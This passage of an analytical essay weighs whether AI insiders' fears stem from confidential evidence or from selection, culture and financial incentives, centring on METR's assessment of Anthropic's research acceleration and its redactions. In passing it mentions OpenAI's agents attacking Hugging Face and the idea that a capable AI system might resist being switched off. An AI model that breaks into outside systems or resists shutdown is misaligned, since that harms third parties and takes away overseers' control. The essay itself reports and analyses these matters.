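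The data covered three recent models that the public had never seen. The Indian Express reports that training ended in July for the model codenamed Model 2, in August to September for Model 3, and in September to October for Model 4. Model 2 was therefore still unreleased at least three months after Anthropic finished training it. That is longer than one would expect from Shlegeris' view that competition now forces companies to release models soon after testing them, though one company's models are too few to refute it.

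### How the index measures acceleration

METR's main figure comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A single benchmark can't track several years of progress, because models fail almost all of it at first and pass almost all of it later. The Epoch index gets around this by estimating how capable each model is and how difficult each benchmark is at the same time. It assumes that a model's score depends on the gap between the two:

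expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should get half the questions right. If s is 0.1, a model ten points above the difficulty should get 73 percent right, and one twenty points above should get 88 percent. If two models took different tests, researchers can still compare them through other models that took both.

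METR then compared how quickly Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025. It estimated that they rose 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR took this to mean that Anthropic had made roughly two years of progress at the historical rate in one year.

The interval understates the uncertainty because it doesn't account for the possibility that METR analysed the data in the wrong way. When METR tried other methods, its estimates ranged from 1.1, which would mean that progress had hardly sped up, to 2.9. Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

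When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are, in which case 1.4 could be too low. Which explanation is right matters a lot, because an acceleration of 1.4 adds less than half as much speed as one of 1.9.

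There are other reasons to be cautious about the headline number. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the apparent acceleration is a return to normal. The index also consists of tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and NewsBreak's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's concern that progress may not have sped up as much on messy tasks.

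### What the secret models added

Anthropic had already disclosed most of the speedup that METR found. Its technical report on Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a figure of 1.7, and METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it included data from newer, unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that about six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 in its report on Claude Opus 5.5. An outsider who believed these reports would have learned little from METR's figure alone.

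But Mowshowitz thinks an outsider who trusted only models that anyone could test could have argued that Claude Mythos was a one-off jump and that progress had otherwise continued at its usual rate. He says the unreleased models rule this out. The forecaster Peter Wildeford likewise wrote that the acceleration is visible only when those models are included.

Secret models therefore made a debatable pattern fairly clear, but outsiders could see the general direction without them. Kinniment and colleagues, who tested public models for METR, concluded on 20 November that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly.

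### Twelvefold productivity

Anthropic's employees gave a much larger number. In informal polls on the company's Slack, those who used its most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. They had reported about half that gain a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

METR considered these answers very weak evidence, according to Infobae, because people gave them with little effort and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. Suppose that half of the time a research project takes is staff work and the other half is waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the staff work 12 times as fast and the experiments take as long as before, the project finishes only about 1.8 times as fast:

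1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.8

The answers may also be wrong about the employees themselves. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, for an earlier claim of a fourfold gain to be true, the company would have to find its AI as useful as having no AI but employees who each did four hours of work in every hour, including in meetings and while thinking. The post calls this very unlikely, but says that coming to believe it would radically shorten its author's forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive. By the same definition, a twelvefold gain would mean that Anthropic would find it equally useful for every technical employee to live through 12 working days each day, which is hard to believe.

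METR had already objected to Anthropic's use of such reports in May, when it reviewed the company's February Risk Report (METR 2026). Anthropic had assessed the dangers of its models partly by surveying staff. METR criticised the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and added that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Slack polls are probably no more reliable than that survey.

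Changes in the answers could be informative even if employees overstate the gain. If they always exaggerate by the same factor, a doubling of the reported gain since Mythos 5 would mean the real gain had doubled too. But people may exaggerate more when they are excited about a new model, and the polls can't distinguish that from a real increase. METR concluded only that the interviews and surveys were consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress.

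### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

A company can progress faster by hiring more people, buying more chips or having better ideas. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the current acceleration. It guessed that AI caused most of it, perhaps about 80 percent, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, and AI's share has probably grown since then.

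This 80 percent matters when comparing METR's result with other people's estimates. If progress runs at twice its old rate and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, then without AI's extra help it would have run at 1.2 times the old rate. AI's contribution is then

2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7

So METR could be right that progress has doubled even if research is less than twice as fast as it would be without AI. The calculation ignores the help that AI gave before October 2025, and including it would raise the 1.7 somewhat.

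Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting them and makes few contributions entirely by itself. But METR saw some signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

METR also looked for anything that might stop the acceleration within the next 12 months. It considered limits on algorithmic progress, data, and computing power for training and experiments, much the same limits that economists have proposed, and saw no evidence of a significant one. It therefore thinks there is a significant risk that further progress will bring even faster acceleration. Whether progress would then keep feeding on itself depends on the feedback condition described earlier, and one year of doubled growth can't show that this condition holds.

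The bottleneck finding is the part of the assessment that most needs inside data, because outsiders can't see how often Anthropic's researchers wait for chips. It is also one of the weakest parts. METR changed its understanding of the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, and said it was not confident in its final conclusion. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic then redacted the analysis.

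### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact any nonpublic information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR wrote that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

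Sam McCandlish, who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. Besides the commercial reasons, he argued that helping rivals go faster would increase the risks that worry METR. ETV Bharat quotes him as saying that Anthropic had made the right call but was "continuing to assess the pros and cons".

His safety argument is reasonable. A document that explains exactly why one company's research has doubled in speed would help every competitor, and faster competitors would leave everyone less time to prepare. But a company that cared only about profit would have removed the same pages, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. Outsiders therefore can't tell which motive led to any particular redaction.

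Brinsa (2026) complains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the public received the verdict without the evidence. METR largely concedes this, acknowledging that people have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal given the stakes. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the report. He also backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would meet much of McCandlish's objection if lawmakers kept the material confidential, since they could check METR's reasoning without giving the material to rival companies.

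METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence "had multiple plausible interpretations", and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to fit it together. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that a stronger case exists than the one it could publish. That may be right, but even the most informative evidence available can be ambiguous, so the redacted evidence need not contain a fact that would settle the matter for anyone who read it.

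### Two versions of the August Risk Report

METR's other report examined a case in which insiders and the public had read different versions of a document. Anthropic published a Risk Report in August 2026 and also wrote a private version, which METR was allowed to read.

In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports. In the private version, according to Brinsa, its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

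METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". It also concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports.

Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its private central estimate, so it wasn't false. But a reader told that a number is not yet two could easily imagine 1.4 or 1.5, and would not guess that the company considered a number above two plausible. If Anthropic had good reason to think its estimate too high, it could have published the estimate and said so in the same sentence.

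This is one of the few cases in which outsiders can say fairly precisely what insiders knew that they did not. For a little under three months, people who had read the private version knew that the speedup was about twofold and might be more, while everyone else knew only that Anthropic put it below twofold. The difference is too modest to convince someone who thought AI harmless that catastrophe is likely, but it gives outsiders a reason to read a company's rounded statements about its own risks with care.

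It may matter more for Anthropic's own rules. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more capable, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the assessment as her colleagues' work, wrote that on her personal reading of their report and the policy, Anthropic seemed to have already crossed this threshold. Anthropic itself applies the policy, however. McCandlish promised that within weeks the company would publish its own analysis of how fast it was progressing, where it stood against the policy, and what new safety and security steps it was taking.

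### Who changed their minds

People have made many estimates of how much AI speeds up work at Anthropic, and some look contradictory only because they measure different things.

| When in 2026 | Who made the estimate | What it measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | Anthropic staff | Their own productivity with AI | 4 times |
| July | Kwa | Output of a researcher with coding agents | More than 2 times |
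| August | Anthropic, in public | Research speed compared with having no AI | Less than 2 times |
| August | Anthropic, in private | Research speed compared with having no AI | Just under 2 times, plausibly more |
| October | Anthropic staff | Their own productivity with AI | About 12 times |
| November | METR | Growth of benchmark scores compared with an earlier period | 1.9 times |

METR's assessors appear to have changed their minds. Mowshowitz writes that the team had not expected substantial acceleration and that the result surprised them. But others at METR had already disagreed with Kwa's estimate in July, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that some disagreement and uncertainty remained within the team after the assessment.

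Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, had predicted beforehand a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz. If he meant the speedup due to AI, his forecast should be compared with the figure of about 1.7 implied by METR's estimates. AI would then be adding roughly 70 percent to the pace of progress, where he had expected 15 to 30 percent. In that case, a well-informed outsider greatly underestimated the acceleration.

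Mowshowitz changed his views only slightly, towards faster progress and fewer bottlenecks, because he had already made bigger changes. He thought others should have anticipated the result. He observed that the report led many people to expect powerful AI sooner. He also quoted Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, who extrapolated from data about Anthropic's internal research and projected that Claude would lead that research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Such extrapolations assume that the recent trend will continue, which is what METR was least sure about.

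This evidence supports a limited version of the claim that inside information makes people more worried. After seeing a company's confidential data, a group of experts concluded that AI was progressing faster than they had thought. They hadn't changed employers, so a new job can't explain the change. Their views ended up close to what Anthropic's leaders were already saying, and McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

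As an experiment, though, it lacked a comparison group of similar experts who followed the news for the same eleven weeks without seeing the data. During that time Coxon resigned, Amodei called for a slowdown and Anthropic published new estimates of its own speed, any of which could have changed an evaluator's mind. Nobody on the team appears to have stated a p(doom) both before and after seeing the data. METR's data also didn't cover alignment or politics, which largely determine how much an increase in research speed should raise anyone's estimate of the risk.

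### What OpenAI's data suggest

METR's assessment covered only Anthropic, and one sceptic has drawn a less alarming conclusion from other companies' data. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses new figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs on real work inside those companies to argue that well-known forecasts greatly exaggerate what AI can do there.

Naam focuses on the task horizon, which is how long a task AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by the time a person would need. He compared OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 percent success with extrapolations of METR's benchmark results and with *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. From June to October, OpenAI's horizon on real tasks grew far more slowly than in either projection, and the gap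 was widening. He attributes this gap to benchmarks, which favour tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong, while real research is messier.

Naam's evidence is a serious objection to the idea that AI systems will soon be able to do months of research alone, but less of an objection to METR's result. METR found faster progress on well-specified tasks and warned that it might not carry over to messy ones, so Naam may be describing that limit. AI could also speed up research without finishing long projects alone. An assistant that reliably handles an hour of work at a time could help a researcher a great deal even if it fails at nearly everything that takes a week.

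AI capabilities can grow more slowly than a dramatic forecast and still grow quickly. Naam calls the real-world capabilities impressive but argues that they are far below the forecasts. His data should reassure anyone who took *AI 2027* as a prediction, though METR's report should still worry people who expected hardly any acceleration.

Naam could make this argument because OpenAI had published detailed data, and he says he used little from Anthropic because it hadn't released anything comparable. So comparing the two companies can't yet resolve the dispute. It would help if Anthropic published the length of the real tasks its models complete, or if an evaluator with access to OpenAI measured acceleration there, as METR did at Anthropic.

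### How independent METR was

Since readers can't check the redacted evidence, they have to decide how far to trust METR. Its funding gives little cause for suspicion, since it runs on donations and took no payment from Anthropic. METR's *Featured Research* states that the organisation accepts no compensation for risk assessments, but that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens, the units companies use to meter use of their models. Bot Mutiny reports that METR used most of Anthropic's free tokens in this assessment to analyse data.

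METR depends more heavily on companies for access, because it can't study a company's secrets without an invitation, and a company that dislikes one report can refuse another. METR's team at Anthropic therefore had the same reason to be tactful as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack. The team also relied heavily on two Anthropic researchers, who collected data, did analysis and gave feedback. METR believed these two knew more than anyone else at the company about measuring acceleration. That made their help valuable, but relying on it also meant that Anthropic's staff influenced how outsiders understood the evidence.

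Still, METR had been willing to criticise the company. In May it wrote that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, and in November it wrote that the August report understated the acceleration. It is also unclear whether Anthropic would have wanted the main estimate to be higher or lower, since faster progress might attract buyers for its shares but could also draw in regulators if AI was driving it.

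While this assessment was still under way, Anthropic began to give a METR team "employee-like access", as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October. The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that the team's six members received company hardware and a place to work. They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and the company cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis. The arrangement is separate from the acceleration assessment, which McCandlish said began well before it.

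Anthropic argues that evaluators need deep access because it can't make all the relevant information public. It also says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. The arrangement partly meets these conditions, but evaluators find it harder to stay operationally independent when they work in the company's office, on its computers, and with its permission. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, also raises questions about independent oversight and transparency.

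The lack of a veto may also be less reassuring than it seems. METR was free to publish its main conclusions in November too, and Anthropic still removed most of the evidence behind them. More evaluators would help, and Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. It has had early discussions with Hugging Face and others. If several of them examined the same confidential evidence about acceleration and reached their conclusions separately, outsiders could at least see whether others shared METR's interpretation.

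## Is it the information that worries insiders, or selection, culture and money?

METR's evaluators saw confidential information at Anthropic without working there, but most insiders who warn of catastrophe took jobs at AI companies. They chose their employer, they spend their days with people who have thought about the danger for years, and many own shares in the company. Any of this could help explain why they are worried, or why they say they are, even if the confidential information contained nothing alarming.

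Each explanation makes a prediction that would help to tell it apart from the others.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Insiders learned something | The same person's estimate rises after they gain access, and rises more if they see more |
| Worried people take the jobs | New employees are as worried on their first day as they are a year later |
| Worried people leave or speak up | A confidential survey of all staff finds much less worry than public statements suggest |
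| Colleagues persuade one another | Worry follows teams and friendships more closely than access, and differs between companies with similar secrets |
| Fear sells | Warnings come mainly from people who profit from them, and stop when they start to cost money |
| Silence pays | People say more in private than in public, and more once they have left or sold their shares |

Several of these explanations can be true of one person. Someone might join Anthropic because they are worried, become more worried after reading an internal report, and keep quiet until their shares vest.

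### Worried people take the jobs

Safety teams attract people who already take the danger seriously, because few people spend their careers trying to prevent something they don't expect to happen. Palisade's interviews overrepresent safety staff, so they would show a lot of worry even if none of those staff had learned anything alarming at work.

This kind of selection can also affect staff outside safety teams. Coxon trained models, but he moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. If other engineers joined for the same reason, Anthropic's staff would be unusually worried even before they saw any confidential information.

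However, selection on entry can't explain why a person's view changes after they join. Aidan Clark's view changed, and apparently so did the views of the once-calm researchers Bahat described. They may have learned something secret, but the cause could equally have been the news about Hugging Face or a conversation with a colleague.

### Why senior staff might worry more

Marks's remark that more senior employees are more concerned looks at first like good evidence for learning, since senior staff see more.

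The same pattern would appear even if nobody ever changed their mind. Suppose 60 of a company's first 100 employees joined because they feared AI. The company then becomes famous and hires 900 more people, many for the pay or the interesting work, and only 180 of those are worried. If the early employees now hold the senior jobs, 60 percent of senior staff are worried, compared with 20 percent of everyone else. These numbers are invented, but Anthropic's history is similar enough to make the explanation plausible.

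Promotion could add to the difference, because leaders who think the danger is great may prefer to promote people who agree with them or can discuss it intelligently. Senior staff have usually spent longer among worried colleagues, so social influence would also produce this pattern.

Two forces should have the opposite effect and make senior staff less worried. Some worried employees resign before they can become senior, and senior staff usually have the most money at stake, which gives them a reason to think their work is safe. If Marks is right, the other causes outweigh both.

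Marks may not be right about the whole company, though. He wrote in a personal capacity and described a general tendency, without saying how many people he had in mind or how he knew their views. To separate the effect of learning from that of joining early, one could look at people Anthropic hired directly into senior jobs in the past year. If they arrived calm and became worried within months, joining early could not be the reason. Social influence still could be, because they would have had new colleagues as well as new information.

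### Two companies with similar secrets

Coxon's comparison of his employers is more useful for judging the effect of culture. He wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*. He found the stakes "well-understood" at Anthropic, but thought that staff there felt locked in a race because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly.

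Both companies train frontier models, use them for research and have had agents break into outside organisations. Neither can see all of the other's secrets, but it would be surprising if only Anthropic held a decisive one. If secrets were the main cause of worry, the two staffs should be about equally worried. If they aren't, that suggests that each company's culture or the kind of person it hires matters a great deal.

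The July statement on pacing AI research fits Coxon's description, since more people from Anthropic than from OpenAI signed it. But the share of each company's staff who signed would be more informative than the totals, and signing doesn't show that someone has internalised anything.

The timing of his move weakens his comparison. He left OpenAI before its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, so he was comparing OpenAI before the attack with Anthropic as it reacted to it. If he had stayed at OpenAI through the summer, he might have found his colleagues there more alarmed. Of his three years at the two companies, he spent only four months at Anthropic, so he also knew far more people at OpenAI and had time to meet the indifferent ones there.

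Being informed of a risk is also different from having "internalised" it. Two engineers could agree that there is a 10 percent chance of extinction, and only one of them might lose sleep over it. Coxon may have been describing how people feel about an estimate, which culture can change without giving them any new information.

### How colleagues persuade one another

A critic of Anthropic argues in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that the company has a strong internal culture with broadly effective altruist views. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members have long ranked AI among the greatest dangers. The critic also thinks that wanting to keep its staff puts the company under strong pressure to appear to share these views.

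The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, accepts that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say, but complains that neither offered any evidence that someone would need a job at an AI company to know. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could cause extinction, he pointed to the Hugging Face attack, and Ball writes that he could have made up the same story himself. In Prospect, Ball attributes the fear to an industry that has come to believe its own myth.

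Ball's account explains how sincere people could be badly wrong together. But Coxon's answer on television is weak evidence for it, because a former employee who knew something confidential would also have had to use a public example. Colleagues can also persuade one another with good arguments as easily as with myths. A new engineer who hears at lunch why a capable system might resist being switched off has learned something, even though the argument was already in print.

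Shared beliefs do reduce how much a crowd of insiders adds to one insider. If people who read the same documents and eat at the same tables make a mistake, they are likely to make it together. For *n* people whose errors all have a correlation of *r* with one another, the average of their opinions is about as reliable as that of this many independent people:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the judgements of 1,300 people have a correlation of only 0.1, they count as about 10 independent judgements. Nobody has measured the real correlation among AI researchers, but it would have to be tiny for 1,300 signatures to count as anything like 1,300 independent judgements.

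Calm employees may be following their colleagues too. If many people at OpenAI have not thought much about extinction, an outsider has no reason to treat their calm as more independent than the fear among Anthropic's employees.

### What Field's survey found

Severin Field, then a fellow on an AI safety programme in Cambridge, surveyed experts to find out what distinguishes the worried from the sceptical (*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 2025). He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers. Of the 111 who answered, about two thirds were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent in AI safety.

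Field asked how familiar the respondents were with four ideas from machine learning and four from AI safety. One of the safety ideas was instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with very different goals to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. Another was scalable oversight, which covers methods of supervising AI as it becomes more capable than its supervisors. Respondents then rated nine statements from 1, for strong disagreement, to 5, for strong agreement. The averages for four of them were:

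| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Safety researchers' answers differed greatly from those of both other groups, but people in industry answered much like academics. Working in the industry was therefore not enough to make these respondents worried. However, the groups are very small. All nine of the safety researchers' published averages are consistent with just seven respondents, and the industry group's averages are consistent with fourteen. Field also counted any industry engineer or researcher in AI, so few or none of the fourteen may have worked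 at a frontier company.

His main finding was that the respondents who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned. Sixty-three percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, while 21 percent knew it well or fairly well. Fifteen percent of those familiar with scalable oversight thought we could always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Twenty-nine percent of those familiar with instrumental convergence expected future AI to be a tool with no goals of its own, again compared with 41 percent of the rest.

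The overall relationship was fairly weak, even though these differences sound large. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity with the idea accounts for roughly 5 percent (0.23 squared) of the variation in that opinion.

Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it. But the correlation between worry and knowledge of AI safety terms could also arise because people who are already worried have a reason to read about the subject. Sceptics have little reason to learn what instrumental convergence means. Something else, such as having a friend in the field, could also produce both the worry and the vocabulary. A survey that asks everyone once can't distinguish between these explanations, because it doesn't record whether the knowledge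 or the worry came first.

Field found most of his safety researchers through the fellowship he was on, which people join because they want to work on AI safety. They would know the terms and be worried whether or not learning the terms had caused their worry.

Field also ran a small experiment that avoids this difficulty. He compared respondents' opinions before and after each read one of four short texts. The texts were assigned at random, so an earlier interest in the subject could not explain any difference between the groups. Three warned of dangers from technology, including a piece by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and part of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of how soon superintelligence might arrive. The fourth was a WIRED article that did not mention AGI or extinction.

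Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but too little to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. It gives some reason to doubt that a single exposure to the arguments convinces sceptics that the risk of catastrophe is high, but it doesn't rule out that a year of hearing them from respected colleagues would.

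None of Field's questions concerned confidential information, so the results have limited bearing on insiders. They do show that people who know more publicly available information about AI safety tend to worry more. A company's employees could therefore be unusually worried merely because they have read more about AI safety than other engineers.

### Who speaks and who leaves

Even if an outsider knew why insiders worry, the public record might give the wrong impression of how many do. Call the share of worried staff *w*, the chance that a worried employee speaks publicly *a*, and the chance that a calm one does *b*. Then:

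worried share of public voices = w × a / (w × a + (1 − w) × b)

A hypothetical company has 1,000 employees, of whom 200 are worried. If 10 percent of the worried employees and 0.5 percent of the calm ones speak up, the public hears from 20 worried employees and 4 calm ones. Worried employees then make up more than 80 percent of those who speak up, although they are only 20 percent of the staff.

Worried employees also have reasons to keep quiet, including their jobs, friends and shares. If Coxon is right that senior colleagues hide their fear from the press, *a* is lower than in the example, and public statements could even understate the worry. Without a survey of everyone, we don't know which error is larger.

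The formula does help in interpreting September 2026. After Coxon posted, Ghaffary reported a wave of support from employees at several companies, including some of his former colleagues. His post probably made it easier for them to say what they already thought, which raises *a* and leaves *w* unchanged, since they can hardly all have changed their minds about extinction within a week. The colleague who wrote in Anthropic's internal chat that they had all been saying this seems to have seen it the same way. A sudden increase in warnings is therefore poor evidence that insiders have just discovered something.

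Resignations also change the mix of views among the staff who remain. If 50 of the 200 worried employees in the example resigned, the worried share would fall from 20 to about 16 percent. The public would read dozens of frightening resignation letters while the staff became calmer on average, even though nobody had changed their mind. A later survey would therefore have to include former staff to measure how working there had affected people's views.

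### Does fear sell?

The crudest explanation for the warnings is that they are advertising. Anthropic had filed confidentially to list its shares in June 2026, three months before Coxon resigned, and newspapers expected it to go public within weeks. Its shares began trading on 19 November at an offer price of $83. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026) reports that the sale raised $81.3 billion, a record.

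Thomas Dekeyser teaches at the University of Southampton and has written a history of people who refused new machines. In an interview with Rascoe (2026), *Could AI kill us all?*, he said that talk of extinction makes AI seem extraordinarily powerful, which suits companies seeking enormous investment. He doesn't claim that anyone planned the warnings. The computer scientist Wendy Hall, who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing" ahead of the listings.

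David Sacks, a technology investor and former White House adviser on AI, has been making this charge for longer. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) reports that in May 2025 he accepted that loss of control and mass unemployment were legitimate worries, but said Anthropic hyped them beyond any evidence and suspected it of having an agenda. Berrien reports in *AI Insiders Reveal The Nightmare Scenario Keeping Them Up At Night* that he has also called the company's safety alerts a "sales pitch".

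There is little to support this theory in Coxon's case. He told Axios that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so he had nothing to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owns equity in OpenAI, which might benefit if buyers and investors left Anthropic, but he accused OpenAI of gambling with people's lives too.

The warnings also did not obviously help Anthropic, which counts against seeing them as a sales pitch. Hall went on to plead with investors not to put money into a company with such values. Sacks, a prominent presidential adviser, demanded that the listing be halted until someone had investigated what Coxon said. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* argues more generally that the companies needed fast growth to justify their valuations, and the warnings encouraged politicians to call for hearings and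 pauses.

Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* (2026) reports that, within days of Coxon's post, Altman called an OpenAI listing in 2026 inadvisable and gave growing fears about AI safety as the main reason. This is some further evidence that he did not think fear sold shares, since he would otherwise have hurried to list. But Nolan had already reported that OpenAI's plans were slipping towards the next year, so Altman may have been giving a respectable reason for a delay he needed anyway.

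Anthropic's successful listing doesn't settle the matter, because nobody can separate the effect of one researcher's post from the other movements in the company's value. Investors' estimates of that value fell from as much as $2 trillion in early October to between $1.2 and $1.3 trillion after technology shares dropped in November, and the shares then closed 17 percent above the offer price on their first day, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that AI could behave unpredictably and advance faster than oversight. It also warned that its position on safety could bring "political backlash", as Stanciuc reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (2026). These warnings don't settle whether the company is sincere either, because companies have to disclose such risks and doing so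 protects them from lawsuits.

How Anthropic handled an alarming fact it could have advertised is a better test of its motives. In August it privately estimated that AI had made its research almost twice as fast, but it told the public only that the speedup was less than twofold. If it had wanted to frighten people into buying its shares, it would have said that AI had roughly doubled the speed of its research.

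### Fear as a way to get regulation

Sacks has a second theory, and most of these objections don't refute it. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that companies shape rules to suit themselves. Large companies can afford lawyers, tests and long approval processes more easily than start-ups can, so an industry leader may welcome expensive rules that keep out competitors.

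Sacks accuses Anthropic of inviting regulation, so the common defence that its warnings do invite regulation doesn't answer him. Any answer has to depend on which rules the company supports. Rules that fall only on the largest developers, as the heaviest duties in California's law do, give start-ups little to fear. Compulsory approval before every release would be closer to what Sacks describes. In August 2026 he claimed that Amodei wanted this, and compared it to waiting in line for a driving licence.

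The critic on the Effective Altruism Forum makes nearly the opposite accusation, asking why Anthropic consistently opposes rules that would slow everyone down. Both critics could be partly right, since a company might favour rules it can easily comply with and resist rules that would stop it. Regulatory capture might then explain some of Anthropic's lobbying, but not why an individual researcher would tell the public that his employer has no plan for controlling superintelligence.

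Sacks's best argument is that it makes no sense to run a frontier AI company if you think frontier AI will end humanity. He made it to CBS News, adding that Amodei should explain how to make the technology safe or step aside, according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*. Marks says developers continue partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believe less responsible rivals would otherwise win. Someone who accepts the second reason can build AI and fear it without lying. But that belief is also very convenient for anyone who wants to keep building AI, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether it is well founded.

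Individuals can profit from warnings even when their employers don't. Big Technology lists podcast appearances, book deals and jobs at campaign groups as possible rewards. Safety researchers also owe their budgets and status to the belief that AI is dangerous. These rewards may influence what people say, and perhaps what they believe, but for most Anthropic employees they are probably small compared with the value of their shares.

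### What silence pays

The listing was expected to turn thousands of current and former Anthropic employees into millionaires on paper. Amodei's 1.3 percent stake was worth about $19.8 billion at the offer price, so a 10 percent fall in the share price would cost him about $2 billion. An ordinary researcher has much less at stake, but it may still be more than they would otherwise earn in their lifetime.

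Money of this kind rewards people for staying, for saying nothing that hurts the company, and for believing that their work won't kill anyone. The last effect is the hardest to detect because people seldom notice it in themselves. Under the LessWrong post *leaving open philanthropy going to anthropic*, a commenter thought that staff with influence over risk assessments would ideally sell their shares. An Anthropic employee with shares replied that the equity didn't affect their decisions much and that they could use it for good ends. They had seriously considered irrevocably pledging all of it to charity, mainly so that at least one employee would visibly have no financial stake.

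The reply may be honest, but it isn't strong evidence, because someone whose judgement was biased by money would probably say the same. The employee's abandoned idea would have been more convincing. For the same reason, Coxon's resignation counts for more than a warning from someone who had already collected their shares. Axios notes that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly those from Google, had been at their companies for years and had presumably vested.

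On balance, money probably makes individual insiders sound less worried than they are. Companies have mixed incentives, since they may want to sound powerful to customers, responsible to governments and safe to investors. Outsiders should therefore be more suspicious of a company's carefully worded statement about risk than of an employee's blunt one. The financial pressure on insiders to sound less worried makes the fear they do express more likely to be sincere, but it doesn't show whether that fear came from secret information, from colleagues or from beliefs they already held when they applied for the job.

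### A study that could separate them

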